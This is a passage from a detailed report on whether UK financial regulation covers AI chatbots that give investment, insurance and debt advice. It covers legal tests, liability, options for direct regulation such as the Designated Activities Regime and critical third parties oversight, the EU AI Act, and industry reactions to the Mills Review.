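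Debt counselling, covered by article 39E, means advising a borrower about the liquidation of a debt under a credit agreement, which is broadly how to pay it off or otherwise end it. Advice can count as debt counselling without recommending a product. Card balances and personal loans are debts under credit agreements, but rent arrears and council tax generally are not.

The challenge to the FCA is strongest on debt counselling, because neither the overseas exclusion nor the publishers' exclusion covers that activity (article 39E). Both are defences to a claim about investments. The business test for debt counselling is also the ordinary one, which does not require the activity to be a business in its own right. An AI company could still argue that it does not give occasional answers about debt by way of business, but it would have fewer defences left if that argument failed.

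### Four questions put through the tests

The table applies these tests to four things a person might type. It assumes that the chatbot answers directly instead of declining to choose, and that its provider is an overseas AI company without FCA authorisation.

| Element | "What is an ISA?" | "Which kind of pension suits someone like me?" | "Here are my accounts, should I sell this fund and buy that one?" | "Which of my debts should I stop paying?" |
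|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Advising on investments | Advising on investments | Advising on investments | Debt counselling |
| Listed kind of product or debt | Doubtful | Met for a personal pension | Met | Met for cards and loans |
| Particular product or debt | Absent | Absent unless the answer names one | Met | Met if the user lists the debts |
| User asks as an investor or borrower | Doubtful | Met | Met | Met |
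| Opinion as well as information | Absent | Met | Met | Met |
| Opinion on dealing in the product or liquidating the debt | Absent | Doubtful | Met | Probably met |
| Business test | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, but easier to meet |
| No exclusion applies | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably met |

The question about ISAs is a request for an explanation. A good answer explains the £20,000 allowance and the difference between holding cash and holding shares, without giving an opinion on what to buy. The user might be an investor or a student writing an essay. Almost anyone could give this answer without it being regulated.

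The pension question invites an opinion about a type of pension, based on the user's circumstances. A chatbot might tell a self-employed designer that a personal pension with a wide choice of funds would suit her better than a simple one with a single default fund. Under article 53, this advice remains generic until the chatbot names a scheme. If she mentions a final-salary pension from an earlier job and the chatbot advises her to transfer it, article 53E becomes relevant.

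If a chatbot can see the user's accounts and replies "yes, sell the first fund and buy the second", its answer meets all five elements of the definition of investment advice. If the answer took the user's holdings into account, it would also be a personal recommendation, so it would probably be regulated advice even under the narrower definition that applies to banks. The FCA's position can still be right about this answer, but only because of the business test or an exclusion. David Geale of the FCA came close to acknowledging the difficulty when he told peers that using AI for recommendations is "when it starts to get blurry", according to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*.

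A person who asks which debts to stop paying might list a credit card, a car loan and two months' rent. If the chatbot advises her to pay the rent and stop paying the card, it has given an opinion on a particular credit debt. An AI company could say that this advice concerns the order of payment, not the liquidation of the debt, but the two are hard to separate when a borrower can't afford to pay everything. If she hasn't listed her debts, the chatbot can offer only general information, such as that rent usually comes before cards.

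### Arranging and promoting

An AI tool could need authorisation for what it does even if it gives no advice. Article 25 covers arranging deals in investments, which includes bringing about a particular transaction for someone and making arrangements with a view to participants buying or selling. An agent that fills in the order and submits it to an investment platform is probably arranging a deal, even if the user chose the fund without help, but a chatbot that only answers the fund question is not.

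Links are harder to classify. The Treasury's Order has an exclusion for merely providing a way for the parties to a deal to communicate, which protects telephone companies and internet providers. A chatbot that selects a platform, passes on the customer's details and receives a fee if the customer invests does considerably more than that. The overseas exclusion can also cover some arranging, so the location of the business would again matter.

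Section 21 of the Act, which restricts financial promotions, has a looser business test and applies to messages from abroad that are capable of having an effect in the UK. But it covers only an "invitation or inducement". In the FCA's view, an inducement must have a promotional element, so a balanced comparison of two funds would not usually qualify. A chatbot that urged the user to invest before a deadline, or displayed an advertisement for a fund, would be much more likely to qualify.

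The personalisation that makes a chatbot's answer look like advice may also prevent it from being an unlawful promotion. One-off communications to a single recipient are exempt if the sender has chosen the product with that person's circumstances in mind and the message isn't part of an organised marketing campaign. A tailored answer to an unprompted question could meet those conditions.

### Financial firms' apps inside ChatGPT

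When an authorised firm puts its own app inside a chatbot, that firm takes part in the conversation. Mills's examples of financial firms connecting to AI interfaces include Aviva, MoneySuperMarket and NatWest, which announced a home-buying service in April 2026.

Suppose the homeowner with the £340 renewal opens an insurer's app in ChatGPT and gets a quote for £270. The insurer is responsible for the quote and for how its app describes the cover. If the app wrongly tells him the policy covers bicycles in a shed, he can complain to the insurer and then to the Ombudsman. The insurer's position is much the same as if it had made the mistake on its own website.

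ChatGPT may then add its own comment on the quote, such as "this is better value than your renewal, so I'd take it." That comment recommends a particular insurance contract, and the insurer may not have written the comment or known about it. Responsibility for it would depend on OpenAI's agreement with the insurer and on how the app works. OpenAI's strongest defence would be that it receives no remuneration for the advice. Taking a commission on each policy would make that defence much weaker.

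The companies could avoid the uncertainty by making the AI company an appointed representative, so that an authorised firm accepts responsibility for agreed parts of its work. They could also program the chatbot to display quotes without commenting on them. In either case, the customer would benefit from knowing which words came from the insurer, because the Ombudsman could consider a complaint about those words but might have no power over the rest.

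### What would follow if the challenge is right

A company prosecuted for advising without authorisation has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. An AI company could cite safeguards built into its product, and perhaps the FCA's statements that general-purpose tools are unregulated. The FCA promises to treat anyone who follows its Perimeter Guidance Manual, in the circumstances the guidance addresses, as having complied. But the statement about chatbots comes from a separate report, and neither document binds a court.

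Customers would have only limited rights under section 26 of the Act. An unauthorised adviser cannot enforce an agreement it makes in the course of the unlawful activity, and the customer can recover what they paid under that agreement, with compensation for any loss from having parted with the money. Someone who used a free chatbot would have no payment to recover. A subscriber might get back her monthly fees, but if she bought a fund elsewhere and it fell in value, that isn't obviously a loss from parting with those fees.

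Section 27 could be worth more to her. It applies when a customer makes an agreement with an authorised firm as a result of something an unauthorised person said or did while unlawfully carrying on a regulated activity. Suppose the woman with £20,000 in savings puts £12,000 into a fund through an investment platform because ChatGPT told her to, and the fund falls by a fifth. If the advice was unlawful, she could ask the platform to return her £12,000 in exchange for the holdings, now worth £9,600. The platform would bear the £2,400 loss even though it had done nothing wrong.

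A court can let the agreement stand if that is just and equitable, and it must consider whether the platform knew that the adviser was breaking the law. A platform that did not know its customer had consulted a chatbot would have a good case. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), however, the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a pension agreement against a man advised by an unregulated introducer in Spain. The pension provider had dealt directly with the introducer. A firm that connects its own app to a chatbot might find it harder to plead ignorance than an ordinary platform would.

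The FCA could also ask a court to order an AI company to compensate customers. But even if the advice was found to be regulated, customers could not on that basis alone go to the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme, which generally protect only customers of authorised firms. The FCA's warning that chatbot users lack those protections would therefore be accurate even if its statement about regulated advice was wrong.

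No court has decided the question, partly because the people best placed to bring a case have little reason to. In England and Wales, only the FCA, a government minister or the Director of Public Prosecutions can prosecute without the Director's consent, and the FCA has said publicly that the activity is unregulated. AI companies gain nothing by inviting a ruling, and a user who lost a few hundred pounds would face expert opponents on several untested points of law. Small claims rarely produce a binding precedent, and a company can settle a larger claim before a court rules. The FCA could bring a test case, as it did in 2020 over business interruption insurance, without first accusing an AI company of a crime.

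### What ordinary law offers instead

If the FCA is right, a user who loses money has to rely on the law that applies to any business. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company providing a service under a contract must use reasonable care and skill. Digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality and match its description. A subscriber to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can therefore argue that an answer fell below the required standard, whether the tool counts as a service or as digital content. Someone using a free version has a weaker claim, because the rules on digital content mostly protect people who have paid, and it may be unclear whether the user gave anything in return for the service.

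Neither standard requires every answer to be correct. A company that warns users about errors and tests its product might have taken reasonable care even if its chatbot quoted an outdated tax rate. A financial adviser must assess whether an investment suits the client, but a general duty of care does not clearly require a chatbot to ask about the user's debts before it answers.

A user could also sue for negligence. Courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses unless the defendant assumed responsibility for the statement. Disclaimers matter much more here than they do to the definition of regulated advice, because a prominent warning not to rely on the answer suggests that the company didn't assume responsibility for it. But consumer law prevents businesses from enforcing unfair terms, so not every disclaimer will protect the company.

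Proving what caused the loss may be just as difficult. The user would need to keep the conversation, show that the answer was wrong when the chatbot gave it, and persuade the court that she would otherwise have acted differently. A chatbot may answer the same question differently next time, so she cannot count on reproducing the mistake.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a 2025 Law Commission discussion paper, covers problems of this kind. An AI system has no legal personality, so a claimant must find a person or company to hold liable, which can be hard when the system acts with some autonomy and its workings are opaque. According to Mills, the paper describes consumer protection law as technology-neutral but possibly in need of reform. The paper was meant to start a discussion and proposed no changes to the law.

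## What direct regulation could consist of

If the law leaves chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter, the FCA and the government could do anything from talking to OpenAI to requiring it to obtain a licence. Mills proposes a staged approach, with stronger measures only if evidence of harm builds up, and leaves open how far the approach should go.

Regulating AI models can mean protecting people from bad advice or keeping the financial system from relying too heavily on a few suppliers. Most of the available powers serve only one of these aims.

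### Bad advice and shared dependence

The woman with £20,000 in savings is at risk from a bad answer. She needs the chatbot to take account of her circumstances and someone to compensate her if it gets them badly wrong. Shared dependence on one model could also hurt people who have never used a chatbot. If a bank, an insurer and a pension company all use the same model to process requests and it fails, customers of all three may be stuck at once. Cloud computing has already caused this kind of trouble. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes an October 2025 outage that affected numerous financial firms.

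Firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly important in the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. These figures cover every kind of AI and don't show how many firms rely on the same model. The 2024 survey came closer to measuring that. In it, the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms named (Lewis Silkin, 2024, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI*).

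Besides outages, Mills warns that firms using similar models could all make the same decision at once, and that regulators may not see how concentrated the supply has become. Identical decisions can do harm even when every system is working. If a dozen lenders use one model to judge loan applications and an update makes it rate self-employed people as riskier, every lender could turn down the same plumber in the same week.

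The two aims overlap when AI agents move customers' money. Some respondents told Mills that agents able to shift savings instantly could make banks more fragile. If a million people used the same agent and each kept £10,000 in savings, one change in interest rates could send £10 billion from one group of banks to another within hours, even if each customer had received good advice.

### The options compared

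The table runs from the lightest option to the heaviest. The times are estimates based on how long similar measures have taken.

| Option | Who has duties | What the company must do | Who decides | Likely time | What a user who lost money gains | Aim served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and talks | Nobody new | Answer questions, if it chooses to | FCA | Weeks to begin | Nothing directly | Both |
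| Amended PERG guidance | Companies whose activity already meets a legal definition | Change the product or seek authorisation | FCA | Several months | No new rights | Better advice |
| Designated Activities Regime (DAR) | Anyone who carries on the named activity | Follow the FCA's rules for that activity | Treasury and Parliament, then FCA | One to three years | Whatever the regulations provide | Mainly better advice |
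| DMCC Act, consumer law | Any business dealing with consumers | Avoid unfair practices | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Available now, but cases take many months | Possible compensation after a CMA case | Better advice |
| DMCC Act, platform powers | Companies the CMA designates | Follow tailored conduct requirements | CMA | A year or more | Usually nothing directly | Fairer ranking and access |
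| Critical Third Parties (CTP) regime | Suppliers the Treasury designates | Manage risks, test services and report incidents | Treasury; Parliament for a wider regime | Months to designate, years to widen | Nothing directly | Less fragile supply |
| New regulated activity | Any company that carries it on | Obtain authorisation and follow the full rules | Treasury and Parliament, then FCA | Two to four years | Access to the Ombudsman | Better advice |

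### Monitoring, talks and guidance

Mills wants the FCA to monitor how people use the tools and to talk to AI companies early about new products. A company considering a paid ranking of savings accounts could then learn about the FCA's concerns while the design was still easy to change.

Talks impose no duties, so an AI company could decline to share its data. The FCA might get further with a formal market study, which would let it demand information. Its competition powers cover financial services generally, not only authorised firms, but an AI company might dispute that its chatbot provides a financial service.

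The thresholds for moving from monitoring to intervention or enforcement would depend on observed consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage, but Mills puts no numbers on them. Observed harm is a difficult standard to apply because the Ombudsman generally cannot consider complaints about chatbots, so the FCA might wait indefinitely if it relied on complaint statistics.

The FCA could collect its own evidence by putting a fixed set of questions to the main chatbots every three months and counting the serious errors. With 1,000 questions and a true error rate of 2%, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000)). That is precise enough to distinguish a tool that gets 2% of answers badly wrong from one that gets 5% badly wrong. The FCA might respond to a 2% rate by publishing the results and to a 5% rate by requesting legal powers. It would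 still have to estimate how many people act on the errors and how much they lose.

The next step up would be for the FCA to amend its guidance by adding worked examples of chatbot conversations to PERG. It would normally consult first, so the change might take several months. The guidance would help a company decide which features to build, but it could only interpret the existing boundary of regulation. If home insurance advice given for no payment is unregulated today, new guidance can't bring it under regulation.

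### Rules for one activity

The Designated Activities Regime (DAR) lets the government regulate an activity without requiring everyone who does it to become an authorised firm. A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* explains that the government created the regime because it did not think everyone active on financial markets should need authorisation.

Section 71K of the Financial Services and Markets Act, *Designated activities*, lets the Treasury name an activity in regulations. The activity must relate or be connected to the UK's financial markets, or to financial products sold to or by people in the UK. Parliament has a say over the regulations under section 71S. The FCA can then write rules for the activity. It can also give directions to particular companies under section 71O, reproduced in LexisNexis' *Designated activities*, but only if the Treasury's regulations permit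 this.

For chatbots, the Treasury might designate "using an automated system to recommend a particular financial product to a consumer in the UK". The FCA could require anyone doing this to disclose commissions, keep a record of the recommendation, check tax rates against an official source and tell users whether they can complain to the Ombudsman. The AI company that earns £30 for recommending the £270 home insurance policy would have to disclose the fee, and perhaps also show the £250 policy that pays it nothing. The rules would apply only to this activity, so the company could continue to help people with recipes and computer code.

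There is already a precedent involving advice. Regulations reproduced in Better Regulation's *Activities specified as designated activities for the purposes of FSMA 2000* cover advising a retail investor in the UK on a "consumer composite investment", a category that includes many investment funds. Read literally, this could already cover a chatbot that recommends a fund, although a company could raise many of the same arguments about what counts as advising. The rules for this activity mainly require clear information for investors on costs and risks, so they wouldn't make a chatbot's owner a regulated adviser. The regulations date from November 2024, and the FCA published its final rules about a year later.

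Direct regulation would not automatically give users who lose money access to the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme. The government could provide a route to redress when designing the regime, and that choice might matter more to consumers than any disclosure rule.

Mills also wants the FCA to have "direct" powers under the DAR. This presumably means the FCA could designate activities without waiting for the Treasury. That would save time, but it would also let the FCA set the limits of its own authority, which elected politicians now set.

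### Consumer law and platform power

The DMCC Act contains two powers that could apply to chatbots, and both belong mainly to the CMA.

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law by treating consumers unfairly, without first going to court. It can order the business to stop, make it compensate customers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These powers would suit a case against a chatbot's owner that hid its referral fees. In the earlier example, customers overpaid by £20 on each of 100,000 insurance renewals. Few would sue over £20, but the CMA could seek the full £2 million on their behalf.

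Consumer law is less suited to unintended errors. If a chatbot quotes last year's capital gains tax rate and nobody has paid its owner to do so, the CMA may struggle to show that the answer is an unfair commercial practice. The CMA also chooses cases that affect many people and doesn't settle individual disputes.

The other power applies to very large technology companies. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. Its turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. An investigation can take nine months, and the CMA then consults on conduct requirements, such as ranking search results fairly. When it gave Google this status in general search in October 2025, it included the AI Overviews that appear above search results but left out the Gemini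 assistant.

This would address the concern that an AI company could become a gatekeeper, sending customers to insurers that pay it and making the rest hard to find, but it wouldn't address poor advice from a chatbot with little market power.

Mills suggests giving "direct" DMCC powers to the FCA and other sector regulators, without specifying which of the two powers. The FCA can already ask a court to stop some breaches of consumer law, so the consumer power would mainly let it decide cases and impose fines itself. Parliament would probably have to legislate first. Until then, the FCA could pass evidence to the CMA, and Mills recommends closer cooperation between them in any case.

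### Overseeing critical suppliers

The CTP regime began as a response to firms' reliance on cloud providers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching this reliance since 2018 and concluded in 2021 that it could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025.

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* traces this test to section 312L of the Act. The regulators usually start the process with a recommendation. The Treasury then talks to the supplier and considers the evidence before making regulations, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties*.

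The Treasury has designated nine companies as critical third parties, including cloud providers but not OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, a week after the Review came out, and covered Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

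Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses. A model that a bank rents from Google Cloud could come under the regime if the regulators treat that service as critical. The government explained in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) that oversight applies only to systemic services provided to the financial sector, so the Gemini app on a customer's phone would not be covered.

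A designated supplier must identify and manage risks to its critical services and stay in close contact with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). It must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. The regulators can demand information and enforce rules, and are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their oversight costs (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

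The regime does not test whether a model gives suitable advice. A chatbot could be very resilient, in that it is always available, and still quote the wrong pension rule every time. The regime also deals better with outages than with firms all making similar decisions, since a model that rejects every self-employed borrower may be running as its developer intended.

If banks came to depend heavily on OpenAI or Anthropic, the Treasury could use the existing test to designate them as critical third parties. The Treasury Committee said in July that the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms as use expands (Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026)). Mills goes further and suggests strengthening the FCA's powers under the regime, which he describes as currently restricted to systemic issues.

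Lowering the level of harm required for designation wouldn't be enough to protect chatbot users. The regime covers services that suppliers provide to financial firms, so it doesn't apply when a consumer asks ChatGPT about a pension. Parliament would also have to change the kind of service the regime covers. The result would be close to a new consumer protection law, and the DAR could probably provide the same protection more simply.

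### Full authorisation

The heaviest option is to create a new regulated activity, such as giving personalised financial recommendations through an automated service. The Treasury would add it to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001*. To cover the American companies, it would also have to decide whether the exclusion for overseas advisers should apply.

An AI company that carried on the activity would need the FCA's permission. The FCA would examine its finances, management and business model before letting it start. Existing banks might need a new permission too, because section 20 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires authorised firms to act within the permissions they hold.

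OpenAI might be able to avoid putting its whole business under FCA supervision by setting up a British subsidiary for financial questions and having ChatGPT pass users to it, much as a supermarket sells insurance through a separate company. The subsidiary would need its own capital, managers who could answer to the FCA, and enough control over the model to do its job. That control might be hard to secure if engineers in San Francisco could change the answers at short notice.

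This route can be slow. The Treasury took a long time to name the cryptoasset activities to be regulated, and firms will not need authorisation for them until October 2027. Targeted support was faster, starting less than two and a half years after the first proposals in December 2023, but it involved firms the FCA already knew.

### What a complaint would demand of a chatbot's owner

Suppose an authorised subsidiary runs the part of a chatbot that answers questions about money. The 45-year-old with £20,000 asks the chatbot what to do with her savings, and it recommends putting £12,000 into a share fund. A year later her investment has fallen by a fifth, to £9,600, and she needs the money for a new roof.

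Under the Consumer Duty, the company would have had to define a target market for the service long before she asked. That is difficult for a product used by students, pensioners and people in debt. The company might decide that fund recommendations are suitable for people who have emergency savings and don't plan to spend the money for five years. The chatbot would then have to ask about both before recommending anything. It should refer someone with mortgage arrears to a debt adviser instead of listing funds.

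The company would also need evidence from testing that the service produces good outcomes for its users, including those who write poorly or are under stress. One test might give the model the same household's finances 100 times with small changes in wording. If the recommendations varied as widely as in the research by Bakshi and colleagues, the company would have to fix the problem or have the model ask another question before answering. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

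Mills expects it to become harder to show that customers understand products when conversations are personal and keep changing. A bank can test whether people understand a standard leaflet, but each chatbot user may read something different. An AI company could instead check users' understanding during the conversation, for example by asking someone with £12,000 what she would do if it fell to £9,600.

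When she complains, the company normally has eight weeks to give a final response, after which she can go to the Ombudsman. Both sides will need a record of the conversation. The company should also have recorded the version of the model, the instructions it was following, any web pages it consulted and any payment from the fund manager. A user who deleted the chat may be surprised that the company still has it. The company would have to explain what it keeps and why, and comply with data protection law.

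The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. If the customer said she could leave the money for ten years and the chatbot explained the risk, the company may have a good defence. If she mentioned the roof in her second message and the chatbot ignored it, she has a strong case. She might argue that she would otherwise have kept the £12,000 in an account paying 4% and would now have £12,480. On that basis, her loss is £2,880.

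The company would also have to explain the recommendation. Asking the model for its reasons isn't reliable, because it can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. The company could learn more by running the conversation again without mentioning the roof. If the recommendation didn't change, the roof probably had little effect on it. The Mills glossary distinguishes how a system works technically from whether a person can understand what it did and what they can do about it. The Ombudsman would mostly need the second kind of explanation.

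Companies would have to pay for complaints that went to the Ombudsman, even when they won. The fee was £650 a case in 2025–26, after a small free allowance. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 5 million adults who use AI to suggest financial steps took a case to the Ombudsman, the fees would total about £3.25 million. A large AI company could absorb that easily, but a start-up with a tenth of those users might find its £325,000 share much harder to pay.

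### Where the rules would be hard to apply

Any rule for financial answers needs a way to recognise them, even in conversations that start on another subject. A man asking a chatbot how to cope with a divorce may mention that his wife wants to keep the house and he wants to keep his pension, and by the tenth message the chatbot could be recommending which assets to give up.

Software that detects financial questions would wrongly flag many messages, because most conversations are about something else. If 1% of a million messages concerned financial decisions, and the software caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would correctly flag 9,500 messages, miss 500 and wrongly flag 19,800. About two-thirds of the financial warnings would appear on messages about something else.

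A rule would be easier to apply if it depended on the chatbot's answer. The company could check whether the chatbot was about to recommend a named product, and only then ask further questions or add disclosures. Such a rule would miss harmful generic advice, such as telling someone with rent arrears to pay off a credit card first, so debt would probably need its own rule.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell their models to companies that build products with them. If a start-up uses one to recommend pensions, a duty on whoever deals with the customer would fall on the start-up. That makes sense, because the developer may not know the customer exists. But the start-up can't inspect or retrain the model, and an update might change the recommendations. The developer could therefore have a narrower duty to document the model, warn business customers about changes and keep the old version available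 for a period.

Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are harder still to regulate. A company that hosts one for British consumers can be regulated like any other provider. But someone who runs one on a home computer is using software without a service provider, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. The FCA could warn people about the risks, but there might be nobody for it to authorise or for the Ombudsman to order to pay.

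Rules for providers based abroad would be easier to define in law than to enforce. The Treasury could define a designated activity to cover recommendations made to people in the UK from anywhere in the world. Large American companies with London offices would have reason to comply, but a small website run from abroad might ignore a fine. The FCA already struggles to remove fraudulent promotions from social media.

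If companies responded to the rules by making their chatbots refuse questions about money, consumers could end up better or worse off. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot what to do with £10,000 in a low-interest account. Because of its answer, 300 of them move the money and earn an extra percentage point, or £100 each in the first year. Another 10 follow bad advice and lose £1,200 each. The group gains £30,000 and loses £12,000, so a chatbot that refused to answer would leave it £18,000 worse off. If 30 people followed bad advice instead of 10, the losses would be £36,000 and refusal would leave the group £6,000 better off.

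The numbers are invented, and totals can make it hard to see who loses, since £1,200 could be a month's rent for one person and a minor setback for another. A well-designed rule could protect plain explanations from liability and apply the heavier duties only to recommendations, giving companies less reason to refuse everything.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU regulates general-purpose models directly through its AI Act, which applies across the economy and reaches companies outside the EU. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group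 if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Act uses "systemic risks" differently from UK financial regulation, to mean large-scale threats that these models pose to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, such as helping someone build weapons. A model could meet every EU requirement and still recommend an unsuitable pension.

The Act classes some financial uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to refuse a loan therefore faces, or will face, detailed requirements on data, records and human oversight. Recommending investments to consumers is not on the list. The Act requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but doesn't require a chatbot to ask about a user's debts before recommending a fund.

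The Act also creates no ombudsman to repay users' losses, though users can complain to an authority about a breach. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. EU law on investment services protects clients of financial advisers, so European regulators face much the same question as the FCA about whether a chatbot is giving advice. A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers dependence on critical suppliers, and the FCA describes it as similar to the CTP regime.

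The AI Act's most useful part for the UK is probably the duty on model developers to give information to companies that build on their models. This information would help the start-up in Leeds test its pension app, but it would still need financial rules to know what counts as a good recommendation.

### A free public service

Regulation might make commercial chatbots safer without making good advice available to people who can't pay for the best models. In recommendation 7, Mills suggests that the FCA consider bringing organisations together to develop a free AI service that provides reliable financial information, guidance and support. The Treasury, consumer groups, financial firms and the Money and Pensions Service (the public body behind the MoneyHelper website) would help design it.

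The service might explain savings and pensions, help people spot scams, and direct them to debt advice or a complaints process. Mills leaves open how to build it. Public bodies could combine their existing services behind one interface or commission a product from an outside company, or the industry could run it under public-interest governance. The FCA might be able to act alone, depending on its resources and how it interprets its powers. But Mills expects a partnership to work better and sees the Money and Pensions Service as a possible operator.

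A public service would have no reason to favour an insurer that paid commission, and its operator could limit it to checked sources, which would help prevent outdated tax rates and invented savings products. It might be less useful to the woman with £20,000. If it offered only guidance, it would explain cash and share funds but leave her main question unanswered. If it recommended a particular fund, it could need the same permissions as anyone else, and someone would have to be liable for its mistakes.

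People would also have to choose the service over a chatbot they already use for everything else. The FCA's savings-account experiment showed that it would have to be easy to use as well as accurate. The recommendation is for the FCA to assess feasibility first, and it includes no budget or launch date. The service could reach more people if it were available inside ChatGPT and similar apps, with its answers clearly labelled.

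The public service could be valuable without any change to the regulatory perimeter, but it would not reduce banks' dependence on a few suppliers. If its operator rented a model from one of those suppliers, an outage could take down both the public service and the banks' own assistants just when customers were looking for help.

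## Responses from industry, lawyers and Parliament, July to September 2026

Trade bodies, comparison websites and the government all supported re-examining the regulatory perimeter, but few said where it should be drawn. Many of those who commented also had a financial interest in the outcome.

| Who | Position on general-purpose AI tools | Main reason given | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of comparison websites | The Consumer Duty should apply to AI companies | The tools already do regulated work | Chatbots could take their customers |
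| PIMFA (wealth managers and advisers) | Consider how the perimeter should evolve | Consumer confidence and a level playing field | Members compete with free answers |
| Investment Association (fund managers) | Secure the perimeter | Trust in long-term saving | Chatbots could help or hurt sales of members' funds |
| Government | Review the perimeter, then decide | People who lack support are turning to AI | Wants AI to spread and more people to get help |
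| FCA | The tools are outside the perimeter and need close monitoring | Parliament sets the boundary | Would have to supervise any new firms |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | No comment on the day of publication | None | Would bear the cost of new duties |

### Firms that compete with chatbots

On 15 July, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee questioned the heads of three comparison websites for an inquiry into consumer insurance. Mark Bailie of Compare the Market said that AI companies were in effect carrying on a regulated activity as unregulated firms, and that the boards of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "should be bound by consumer duty". His words come from the committee's *The regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026), a transcript that witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct. If Bailie is right that the activity is regulated, the companies may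 already be breaking the law, as the solicitor Gareth Fatchett suggested about investment advice a month later.

Comparison websites could lose a lot of revenue if customers take a recommendation from ChatGPT and then buy directly from the insurer, because the websites earn nothing from those sales. About 80% of people who switch car or home insurer buy through a comparison website, according to Steve Dukes of Confused.com. Compare the Market sold about 10 million policies in the year to June 2025 and earned about £420 million from insurance, or roughly £42 a policy.

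Peter Duffy, who runs MONY Group, the owner of MoneySuperMarket, objected to the technology itself. He argued that a regulated market needs repeatable, explainable and auditable answers, whereas language models work on probabilities. Repeatability is the weakest of his three requirements, because the FCA authorises human advisers, who don't give identical answers either. In the tests by Bakshi and colleagues, the models' advice also changed little when the researchers repeated a request.

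Bailie gave an example of why an audit trail matters. A Compare the Market customer had disclosed that their windows had no locks, then received a policy that excluded burglaries where there were no window locks. The company's records showed that the customer had answered correctly. The insurer investigated, found that it had misread the data, and had to put things right for another 56 customers who hadn't noticed. A chatbot's owner may also keep records, but has no comparable duty to look for other people affected by an error.

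Lord Hill asked how anyone could put a consumer duty on an algorithm. Duffy replied that organisations that cannot meet the duty should not sell financial services in the UK. The duty would legally fall on the company behind the algorithm.

Wealth managers and advisers were less specific. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, their trade body, welcomed the attention to the perimeter and wanted "a level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. John Allan of the Investment Association praised the FCA's "commitment" to secure the perimeter, although the FCA had only received a recommendation at that point. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells behavioural-finance software to wealth managers, doubted that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" could close the advice gap without really understanding the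 client.

Some advisers saw AI as a technology to adopt as well as a competitor. In his September column *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?*, Andrew Goodwin (2026), who runs the advice firm Truly Independent, described the Review as tangible evidence that the FCA was playing catch-up.

San Nakra-Shah of the consultancy ChilliMint Europe told Retail Banker International that she expects banks and insurers to compete to become the option an AI recommends. A company that makes financial products, such as an insurer, could therefore gain from the same chatbot that takes customers from a broker, and might care more about whether it ranks products fairly than about who needs a licence.

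### Consumer groups and the AI companies

Consumer and debt-advice groups had told Mills that AI had misled people, but evidence that people follow wrong answers doesn't show which legal remedy would work best. Which?'s March response to the Review was aimed mainly at companies already inside the regulatory perimeter. These groups have less obvious commercial interests than the comparison websites, though Which? has some connection to that market. Duffy told peers that MONY Group supplies Which?'s comparison service.

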